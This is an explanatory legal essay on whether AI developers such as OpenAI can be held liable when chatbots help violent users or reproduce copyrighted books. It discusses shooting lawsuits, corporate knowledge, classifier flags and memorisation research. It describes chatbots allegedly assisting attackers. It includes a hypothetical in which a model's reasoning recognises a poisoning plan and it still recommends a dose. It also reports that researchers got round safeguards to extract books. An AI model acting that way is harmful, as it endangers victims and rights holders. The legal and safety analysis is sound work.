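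Negligent entrustment means giving something to a person who you know, or should know, is likely to use it dangerously, such as lending a car to someone who is drunk. Unlike aiding and abetting, it does not require the lender to know of a plan to do wrong. But OpenAI would have needed reason to think Ikner was dangerous. The claim would fit Tumbler Ridge better if OpenAI had knowingly let Van Rootselaar return.

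In September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the widow's suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. The alleged help came much closer to the attack than in Tumbler Ridge, but the case that OpenAI knew of the danger is much weaker.

The widow also prepared for a defence under section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law under which an online service is not treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. This is why people who sue Facebook over a user's post usually lose. According to Law Commentary's *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT*, the widow argues that section 230 does not apply because the chatbot generates the content itself.

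The Act's wording seems to support her. Anyone responsible even in part for creating information counts as its provider, and OpenAI's model composed the replies. At the 2023 hearing in a companion case to *Taamneh*, Justice Gorsuch also suggested that the Act would not protect text written by AI. OpenAI could answer that some replies repeat what a website or the user wrote. That argument might protect an occasional quotation, but probably not a conversation in which the model gives advice.

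A claim that OpenAI failed to report a user is different, because the user wrote the messages at issue. Section 230 may still not help OpenAI much. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), the owner of a modelling website allegedly knew that two men were using it to find women to rape, and did not warn its members. The Ninth Circuit let the failure-to-warn claim continue, because a warning would not have required the website to remove or edit anything its members had posted.

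OpenAI invoked section 230 in a suit by the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, according to *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*. News reports of its motions in the two shooting cases do not mention that defence. In Florida, OpenAI seems to be relying on free speech, since Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes the widow's reply that the First Amendment does not excuse the company's conduct. The Florida court does not seem to have decided the motion yet.

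### A murder charge for a company

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI on 21 April 2026. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes him as saying that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". He relies on the state's law on principals, under which anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be a principal to it, and so as guilty as the person who carried it out, if someone commits or attempts the crime.

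Prosecutors subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, and on reporting possible crimes to the police. They also asked for charts of its managers on three dates, a list of everyone who worked on ChatGPT, and its public statements about the shooting. OpenAI responded that month with a "commitment to community safety", promising to balance safety against privacy and other civil liberties. Uthmeier's office soon extended the investigation to the murders of two doctoral students at the University of South Florida, after learning that the main suspect had used ChatGPT. Nobody seems to have reported any charge against OpenAI by early December 2026.

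Uthmeier's remark about a person points to the main problem with the case, which is proving intent. A human adviser who knowingly answered a gunman's questions could be guilty because a jury could infer that he wanted the attack to happen. Under Florida's standard jury instructions, a principal must have had a "conscious intent" that the crime take place, and must have said or done something meant to bring it about. ChatGPT is not a legal person and cannot be a defendant, so whatever goes on inside the model, prosecutors have to show that OpenAI or someone who works there had that intent.

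American courts will usually convict a company of an employee's crime if the employee committed it on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Some courts also combine what different employees knew, so that a company cannot escape liability by dividing information among them. This would not help a prosecution over the Florida State shooting, because apparently no employee knew anything about Ikner. Combining employees' knowledge would not prove intent either, because it does not show that any of them wanted a shooting.

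Executives may well have known that ChatGPT would sometimes answer people who planned violence, but under *Smith & Wesson* such general knowledge does not make a company an accomplice. Prosecutors would need evidence more like that against Backpage's staff. The subpoena could show who was responsible for safety and what rules they were supposed to follow, but its published list does not include employees' messages to each other, where evidence of intent usually turns up.

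Tumbler Ridge would be a better case for a prosecutor, because identifiable people at OpenAI reviewed the conversations and made a decision. The plaintiffs say someone overruled the investigators to protect the company's reputation. If so, that was a bad motive for keeping quiet, but someone trying to avoid publicity would not want a massacre. Closing the account would also be strong evidence that a manager did not want Van Rootselaar to succeed.

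A Florida prosecutor could avoid having to prove intent by charging manslaughter, which can rest on reckless disregard for human life. OpenAI would then be charged for its own recklessness rather than as an accomplice, and prosecutors would have to prove that it caused the deaths. OpenAI could also raise section 230 as a defense, which does not limit federal criminal law but bars state charges that conflict with section 230.

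In its civil suit against OpenAI and Altman, filed on 1 June, Florida says that mass shooters have been "aided and abetted" (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Complaint*, 2026), but its claims are for deceptive trade practices and public nuisance. These claims avoid the question of intent, because the state mainly has to show that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety or endangered the public, not that it joined in anyone's crime.

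In September Uthmeier proposed a criminal law for AI companies. He said that you "can't lock up a company behind bars", and that his office was still trying to establish what executives had intended and how much they knew, as WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) reports. The law would make any company that owns, controls or distributes an AI product liable if the product takes part in a crime. Courts could fine the company, order it to pay victims, appoint a monitor or suspend its business in the state, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*.

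Nobody had drafted the bill at that point, so it is unclear whether prosecutors would still have to prove knowledge or intent. As Uthmeier describes it, the proposal resembles vicarious liability because it bases liability on control of the product. It would make a developer criminally responsible for conversations no employee had seen, which is hard to justify for a company that had taken reasonable precautions. Florida's legislature is unlikely to consider it before March 2027.

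## What "knowledge" means for a trained model

Apparently no OpenAI employee had seen the chats of the man accused of the Florida State shooting, but the company's computers had processed every word. In a claim for aiding and abetting, a court may have to decide whether a developer "knew" something that only its machines had processed. Judges have few precedents for this, and one of the closest is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), about contracts that two computer programs made overnight.

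Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges and placed most of the orders on Quoine's. Over the next six days the number of offers on the exchange fell. On the night of 19 April, Quoine's software calculated that two customers could no longer cover their loans, so it automatically bought ether for them with bitcoin. The best remaining offers came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software had priced ether at about ten bitcoins each, when the going rate was about 0.04. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoins for 309 ether, roughly 250 times what the ether was worth.

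Quoine cancelled the trades the next day and B2C2 sued. Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake, a rule that can release a party from a contract if the other side knew of its mistake about the terms. In Singapore, having reason to know of the mistake can be enough if the other side also behaved unconscionably. The defence was hard to apply because nobody at B2C2 had known about the trades until they were over.

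Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2 who wrote almost all of its software, had set the price of ten. The software worked out its prices from other traders' offers and would have stopped if there were none, so he gave it a fixed price to fall back on. The program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, and it could do only what he had programmed it to do. Four of the five judges therefore asked whether Boonen had written in that price with actual or constructive knowledge that only a mistaken trader would accept it, and whether he was trying to exploit the mistake.

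The majority found that Boonen had neither the knowledge nor the motive. He mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he had not thought in detail about who might accept the price. The majority also held that the customers were mistaken about whether the exchange was working, not about a term of the contract. That was enough to defeat the main version of the defence.

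Critics of the trial judgment had objected that a programmer cannot foresee a future mistake. The majority answered that he need only know the type of mistake, not its details. The judges also took into account anything B2C2 learned between writing the program and making the trades. Otherwise a firm could discover an error, leave its software running to profit from it, and argue that it hadn't known of the error when it wrote the program.

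Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He pointed out that B2C2 had recognised the problem as soon as a person looked, since Boonen's email the next morning had the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have understood, and would have let Quoine undo the trades. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". The majority thought it artificial to imagine a trader watching, because both sides had chosen to trade without one.

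### A program that nobody wrote

Boonen typed the number that caused the dispute, but a trained model has no equivalent line of code. Its engineers choose the training data and write the training program. Training then sets billions of weights, and each answer depends on a great many of them at once. Most assistants also choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If a court asked what the engineers were thinking about a particular answer when they built the model, it would almost never find that the developer knew anything about that answer.

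The Singapore judges did not go that far, because they confined their reasoning to deterministic programs. The trial judge expected the law to develop, particularly for an artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

Some of the majority's reasoning still applies. A developer can know that its model will give a certain type of answer without knowing which user will ask for it, and what the developer learns after release matters as much as what it knew before. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, a law article on negligence, makes a related point about AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. It expects developers to argue that a harm was unforeseeable because the exact way it happened was new or obscure, and objects that this argument misplaces responsibility. The objection seems right for negligence, where the defendant only has to foresee the general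 kind of harm.

Mance used his test to decide whether to reverse a windfall. It looks even better suited to a chatbot, since any reasonable person reading the poisoner's week of questions would have understood them. But using it to make a company an accomplice to murder would punish the company as though someone there had read the conversation. Courts would treat what a company would have known if it had looked as at most constructive knowledge, and aiding and abetting generally requires more.

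### Whose knowledge belongs to the company

A company has no mind either, so courts attribute its employees' knowledge to it. They usually do this for facts that employees learn in their work and that matter to their duties, even if the employees tell no one. If a moderator reads a threat, the company therefore knows about it, but it probably doesn't if only a cleaner glimpses the threat on a screen. The rule makes sense because the moderator has a duty to report the threat and can do so.

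Like moderators, the annotators who rate a model's answers during training are employees who see what the model does. Henderson and colleagues imagine a company that tells its annotators to reward helpful answers but forgets to make an exception for criminal requests. An annotator who then gives a high rating to a good answer to such a request has knowingly made the model better at helping criminals, on the company's instructions. They think such a lapse would be rare and would have to be egregious. The annotator's knowledge would also be about a kind of request, so a plaintiff would still have to connect it to a particular crime.

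If the model itself were an agent, its "knowledge" would belong to the company in the same way. In law an agent is someone who acts for another person and under that person's control, but the American Law Institute's restatement of agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. Shruti Rajagopalan, in an article that Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) excerpts, notes that the law has recognised nonhuman legal persons for two thousand years, from Roman associations to Hindu idols and rivers. All of them acted through human officeholders whom a court could question, prosecute or replace. AI agents, by contrast, act without legal status and sometimes without an identifiable person responsible for them.

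Rajagopalan does not think that making AI systems legal persons would solve the problem, and neither do Gervais and Nay (2026). In *The Phantom Agent*, they argue that courts can attribute an AI system's conduct to people or companies without giving the system rights. They propose factors for deciding when to treat such conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and apply them to death claims against a chatbot provider.

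Attributing conduct is easier than attributing knowledge. If a company's crane falls on a passer-by, the company may have to pay without any proof of knowledge. A plaintiff who alleges aiding and abetting must prove that somebody knew, and there are five places to look for that knowledge.

### General awareness of misuse

Every large developer knows that some people misuse its assistant. With enough users, some misuse is certain, and that certainty can count as intent under the tort principle that Justice Sotomayor cited in *Cox*. There is also a practical argument for counting this general awareness as knowledge. If only specific knowledge matters, a developer may be safer if it avoids finding out what its model outputs. Henderson and colleagues add that a developer that keeps correcting its model produces evidence that it knew about the faults. If general awareness were enough, staying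 ignorant would gain a large developer very little, because it already has that awareness.

General knowledge that some users are criminals is a poor basis for liability, because phone companies and hardware shops are just as certain of this about their customers. The Supreme Court refused to hold the platforms liable on that basis in *Taamneh*, and the gun makers in *Smith & Wesson*. Every AI developer has this knowledge, so the test also cannot distinguish careful developers from reckless ones. The Columbia article *Contributory Copyright Infringement* describes the dilemma in copyright, where requiring actual knowledge encourages wilful blindness, while imposing liability regardless of knowledge would burden innovation.

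General awareness is a better reason to require a developer to take care than to call it an accomplice. Henderson and colleagues suggest a narrower rule for false statements, under which a company might be liable if it knows that its software regularly produces a particular falsehood and does nothing about it. They would also protect developers that try to fix their models, using a lesser-known part of section 230 that shields online services when they remove objectionable material in good faith. They admit that this provision may not cover every kind of generated text.

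### Text inside the weights

The Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics. But a developer can have a novel stored in its model without knowing that the model can reproduce it, just as a librarian can have a book on the shelf without knowing what is on page 200. The librarian could at least open the book, while no engineer can find a novel by reading the weights. The developer can, however, test the model's outputs, so it matters how much it would have learned from such tests.

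Developers tend to describe memorisation as a rare fault, while authors tend to describe models as copying machines. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models that anyone can download for memorisation of 200 books from Books3, the pirate collection in the NVIDIA case. The researchers picked half of the books at random and chose the rest deliberately, including bestsellers, obscure titles and books by authors suing Meta.

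The researchers cut each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). For each passage, they calculated how likely a model was to continue the first half with the exact text of the second. They counted the passage as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1%, which is far above chance for an exact match of 50 tokens. Even a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would get all 50 right only about once in 200 attempts.

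To check for false positives, the researchers ran the method on four books published after Meta's Llama 3.1 models had finished training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came near the threshold. They also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model not trained on whole copyrighted books, on *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The model reproduced only famous passages that the book quotes, including some from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. So a model can reproduce a book's most quoted lines even if its developer left the book out of the training data.

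The larger Llama 3.1 model, with 70 billion weights, had memorised only about 0.6% of a random sample of passages from Books3, but the figures for individual books were very different. The table gives the share of each book covered by passages that a model would complete exactly in at least one of 100 attempts.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
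| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

Richard Kadrey, the first-named plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*, wrote *Sandman Slim*. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984*, and the researchers extracted nearly the whole Harry Potter book from it in one continuous text. Most models had not memorised most of the books.

A developer that knows only how much its model memorises on average knows almost nothing about a given book. Meta could truthfully say that its model memorises very little, even though the model contains J. K. Rowling's novel. Constructive knowledge should also vary from book to book. A developer has good reason to suspect that its model has memorised a famous book that people quote all over the internet, and much less reason to suspect that it has memorised a less famous one such as *Sandman Slim*.

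The tests are also practical for a large developer. Cooper and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments in the equivalent of 394 days on one AI chip, or about three hours each. At that rate, testing one model on all of the nearly 200,000 books in Books3 would take about 26,000 chip-days, and more for a very large model. A company that trains such models on thousands of chips could do this in weeks, so it would struggle to claim that it had no way of knowing.

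The systems that most people use have safeguards that these open models lack. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four such protected systems in August and September 2025. The researchers recovered 95.8% of the same Harry Potter book from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 and 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They had to get round safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1, but not in the other two. Most of their attempts on other copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. These models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. The researchers used different settings for each model and warn against ranking the models by the results.

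Some of these figures are less reliable than others. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book after fine-tuning. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that the procedure behind this number is invalid. The procedure counted matches as short as five words, whereas researchers usually require 50 tokens, or about 37 words. It pooled 100 attempts at each excerpt, so the models produced about 100 times as much text as the book contained. The prompts also included detailed summaries of the excerpts, which could have revealed some of the wording. Cooper accepts that *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* found some genuine copying, in runs of hundreds of words, and that fine-tuning can lead models to output memorised text. He published the criticism after prospective plaintiffs asked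 him about using the paper in court.

If a developer knows of a paper measuring what its model can recite, that knowledge should count only for as much as the paper proves. Even a sound measurement doesn't show that anyone has asked the model for that material in order to infringe.

### A notice about an item or a user

A notice has the advantage that somebody at the company reads it. On 9 September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI about their results and gave them 90 days before publication. All except xAI acknowledged the message. By late November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's app, but the method still worked on some of the systems when the 90 days ended.

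After that message, the companies could hardly claim not to know what these models could do with these books. The notice was more precise than the evidence Judge Stein thought sufficient against OpenAI in 2025, which included press reports and a general complaint from the Times. But it came from researchers who had worked hard to extract the text, and it did not identify any user who had done the same. In American copyright law since *Cox*, the notice would mainly help to prove wilfulness if a court held that the developer had made the copies itself.

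A developer cannot delete a book from a model the way Napster could delete a file name from its index. A fair rule would therefore require reasonable steps, such as a filter for that book, and would not treat every later failure as proof of bad faith.

A notice about a user is easier to act on. Suppose the business partner in the poisoning example finds the man's chats on a shared computer and sends them to the developer. The company then has a name, a victim and a method. It cannot simply believe the message, because people make false accusations against former spouses and business rivals, but it can check the account's logs in a few minutes. If the logs confirm the story, the company has actual knowledge, and if it refuses to open them, the partner's family could argue wilful blindness.

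### A flag from a classifier

Developers use classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as threats and ordinary conversation, because nobody could read every chat. Most flags come without context.

Suppose an assistant has 100 million users, 1,000 of whom are planning violence, and a classifier correctly labels 99.9% of the planners and 99.9% of everyone else. It flags 999 of the 1,000 planners, but it also wrongly flags 99,999 other users. Only about 1% of the flagged users are therefore planning violence. The rest might be novelists, worried parents, or people who were briefly angry.

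Each person on the list has only about a one in a hundred chance of being a planner. That is far from the "high probability" that *Global-Tech* requires for wilful blindness, let alone knowledge. A lawyer could still truthfully tell a jury that a system with 99.9% accuracy had identified the killer. The company can also be almost certain that the list includes about a thousand planners. Its position is much like that of the gun makers, who knew that some dealers were crooked but not which ones, except that planners are a thousand times more common on its list than among its customers as a whole.

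The company can improve the odds by having people read the flagged conversations. The table assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's.

| People still under suspicion | Planners | Others | Share who are planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the classifier | 999 | 99,999 | 1% |
| After reviewers who are right 95% of the time | 949 | 5,000 | 16% |
| After reviewers who are right 99% of the time | 989 | 1,000 | 50% |

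At ten minutes a case, the review would take nearly 17,000 hours, or about eight people working full time for a year, which a large developer can afford. The assumption about mistakes is weaker, because if the classifier wrongly flags a crime novelist's drafts, a reviewer who reads the same drafts may well make the same mistake. Reviewers do better when they can use other information, such as earlier conversations, an address, or signs that the user has bought a weapon.

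Human review also changes the legal position, because once a person understands what the user wrote, the company has knowledge in the ordinary way. The allegation in the Tumbler Ridge suits that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat is therefore much more damaging than the flag that led them to the account.

The developer can also set the classifier to flag fewer people. If it caught only half of the planners but wrongly flagged one in a million other users, the list would have 500 planners and about 100 others. A flagged user would then probably be a planner, but the classifier would miss the other 500 planners. To work out what a company learned from a flag, lawyers need more than a single accuracy figure. They need to know how often the classifier catches planners, how often it wrongly flags others, and how many planners there were to find.

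A developer that built such a system and never opened the list would probably not be an accomplice to any one attack. But it would have trouble showing that it took reasonable care, because the cost of review is known and it would have to explain why it paid for a detector and ignored the results.

### When a model seems to recognise a plan

Many assistants write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose that, in the poisoning example, this text included the sentence "The user appears to want to kill his business partner", and the assistant then recommended a dose. The family would say that this is what an employee's guilty knowledge would look like. A pharmacist who thought the same thing and handed over the poison would be in serious trouble, and so might the pharmacist's employer. The family could also cite *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and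 Balkin, 2024), which argues that nobody should get a lower duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a human one.

Henderson and colleagues would object that AI has no state of mind and that looking for one is largely fruitless. Dan Burk, whose work is on Grimmelmann's reading list in *AI and Defamation*, goes further and argues that AI output is not meaningful enough to defame anyone. On that view, the sentence about the business partner expresses no belief. A less philosophical objection is that the written reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer. A model might write the same sentence about a user who is plotting a detective story.

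A court could assess a model's written warning about a user without deciding whether models understand anything. It could treat the warning like a classifier's flag and ask how often such warnings are correct. If they are nearly always right, the developer had a good warning system and should explain why it did not act on this one. That supports a negligence claim, but it does not show that the company knew of the warning. An employee's knowledge counts as the company's partly on the assumption that the employee could have told someone, which an assistant with no means of alerting staff could not do.

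If the developer lets the assistant send alerts and an employee receives one, the ordinary rules apply. If courts instead treated every line of the assistant's reasoning as the company's knowledge, developers would have a reason to stop storing that reasoning or to train their models not to write such lines. Either change would deprive their safety staff of a useful warning.

### Standards that need no state of mind

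Ayres and Balkin would avoid much of this inquiry. They propose that the law presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, and that it hold the people who design and run the program to a standard of reasonable care. This would apply even where a human defendant would be liable only for recklessness, knowledge or purpose.

Ayres and Balkin's main argument is that the reason for requiring a guilty mind does not apply to programs. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about online threats, the Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that the speaker understood the threatening nature of his messages, because people who fear punishment for an honest mistake may also hold back lawful speech. Ayres and Balkin reply that a program has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear.

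Henderson and colleagues warn that a developer facing wide liability for false statements could build a system that says only nice things about people, or nothing at all, and so hides true information about a sexual predator. Ayres and Balkin accept that listeners have an interest in a program's output, but answer that courts do not normally protect a defamatory speaker just because an audience wanted to hear him. That is a good answer for lies about a named person, but it is less convincing for an assistant that refuses to discuss poisons with toxicologists because one user in a hundred million might be a murderer.

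The proposal is meant to keep harm from going unpunished because the program that caused it has no intentions. Secondary liability cases don't always have that problem. In the poisoning example, the man who bought the subscription had intentions, and the family's difficulty is deciding how much blame the developer shares. A rule that presumed intent from foreseeable harm would make the developer an accomplice whenever it had been careless. Negligence law already covers carelessness without labeling the company a participant in murder. The presumption would be more useful where the user is innocent too, such as when an assistant invents a criminal record for someone and the user repeats it in good faith.

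In copyright, Ayres and Balkin suggest that a developer should be able to claim fair use only if it takes reasonable steps against infringement, such as filtering outputs and responding to copyright owners' complaints. *Cox* leaves room for this in claims of direct copying, because the decision did not concern them. In the *Like Company* case, Advocate General Szpunar came closer to their proposal, advising that a provider should answer for a chatbot's copying if it fails to take effective measures.

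*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the machine's behaviour and proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws. Such an assistant should refuse to help the poisoner, whatever its developer knows about him. But some users will get past any safeguard, and there will still be a question of who must compensate the victim's family. A good safeguard would be evidence that the developer had taken reasonable care.
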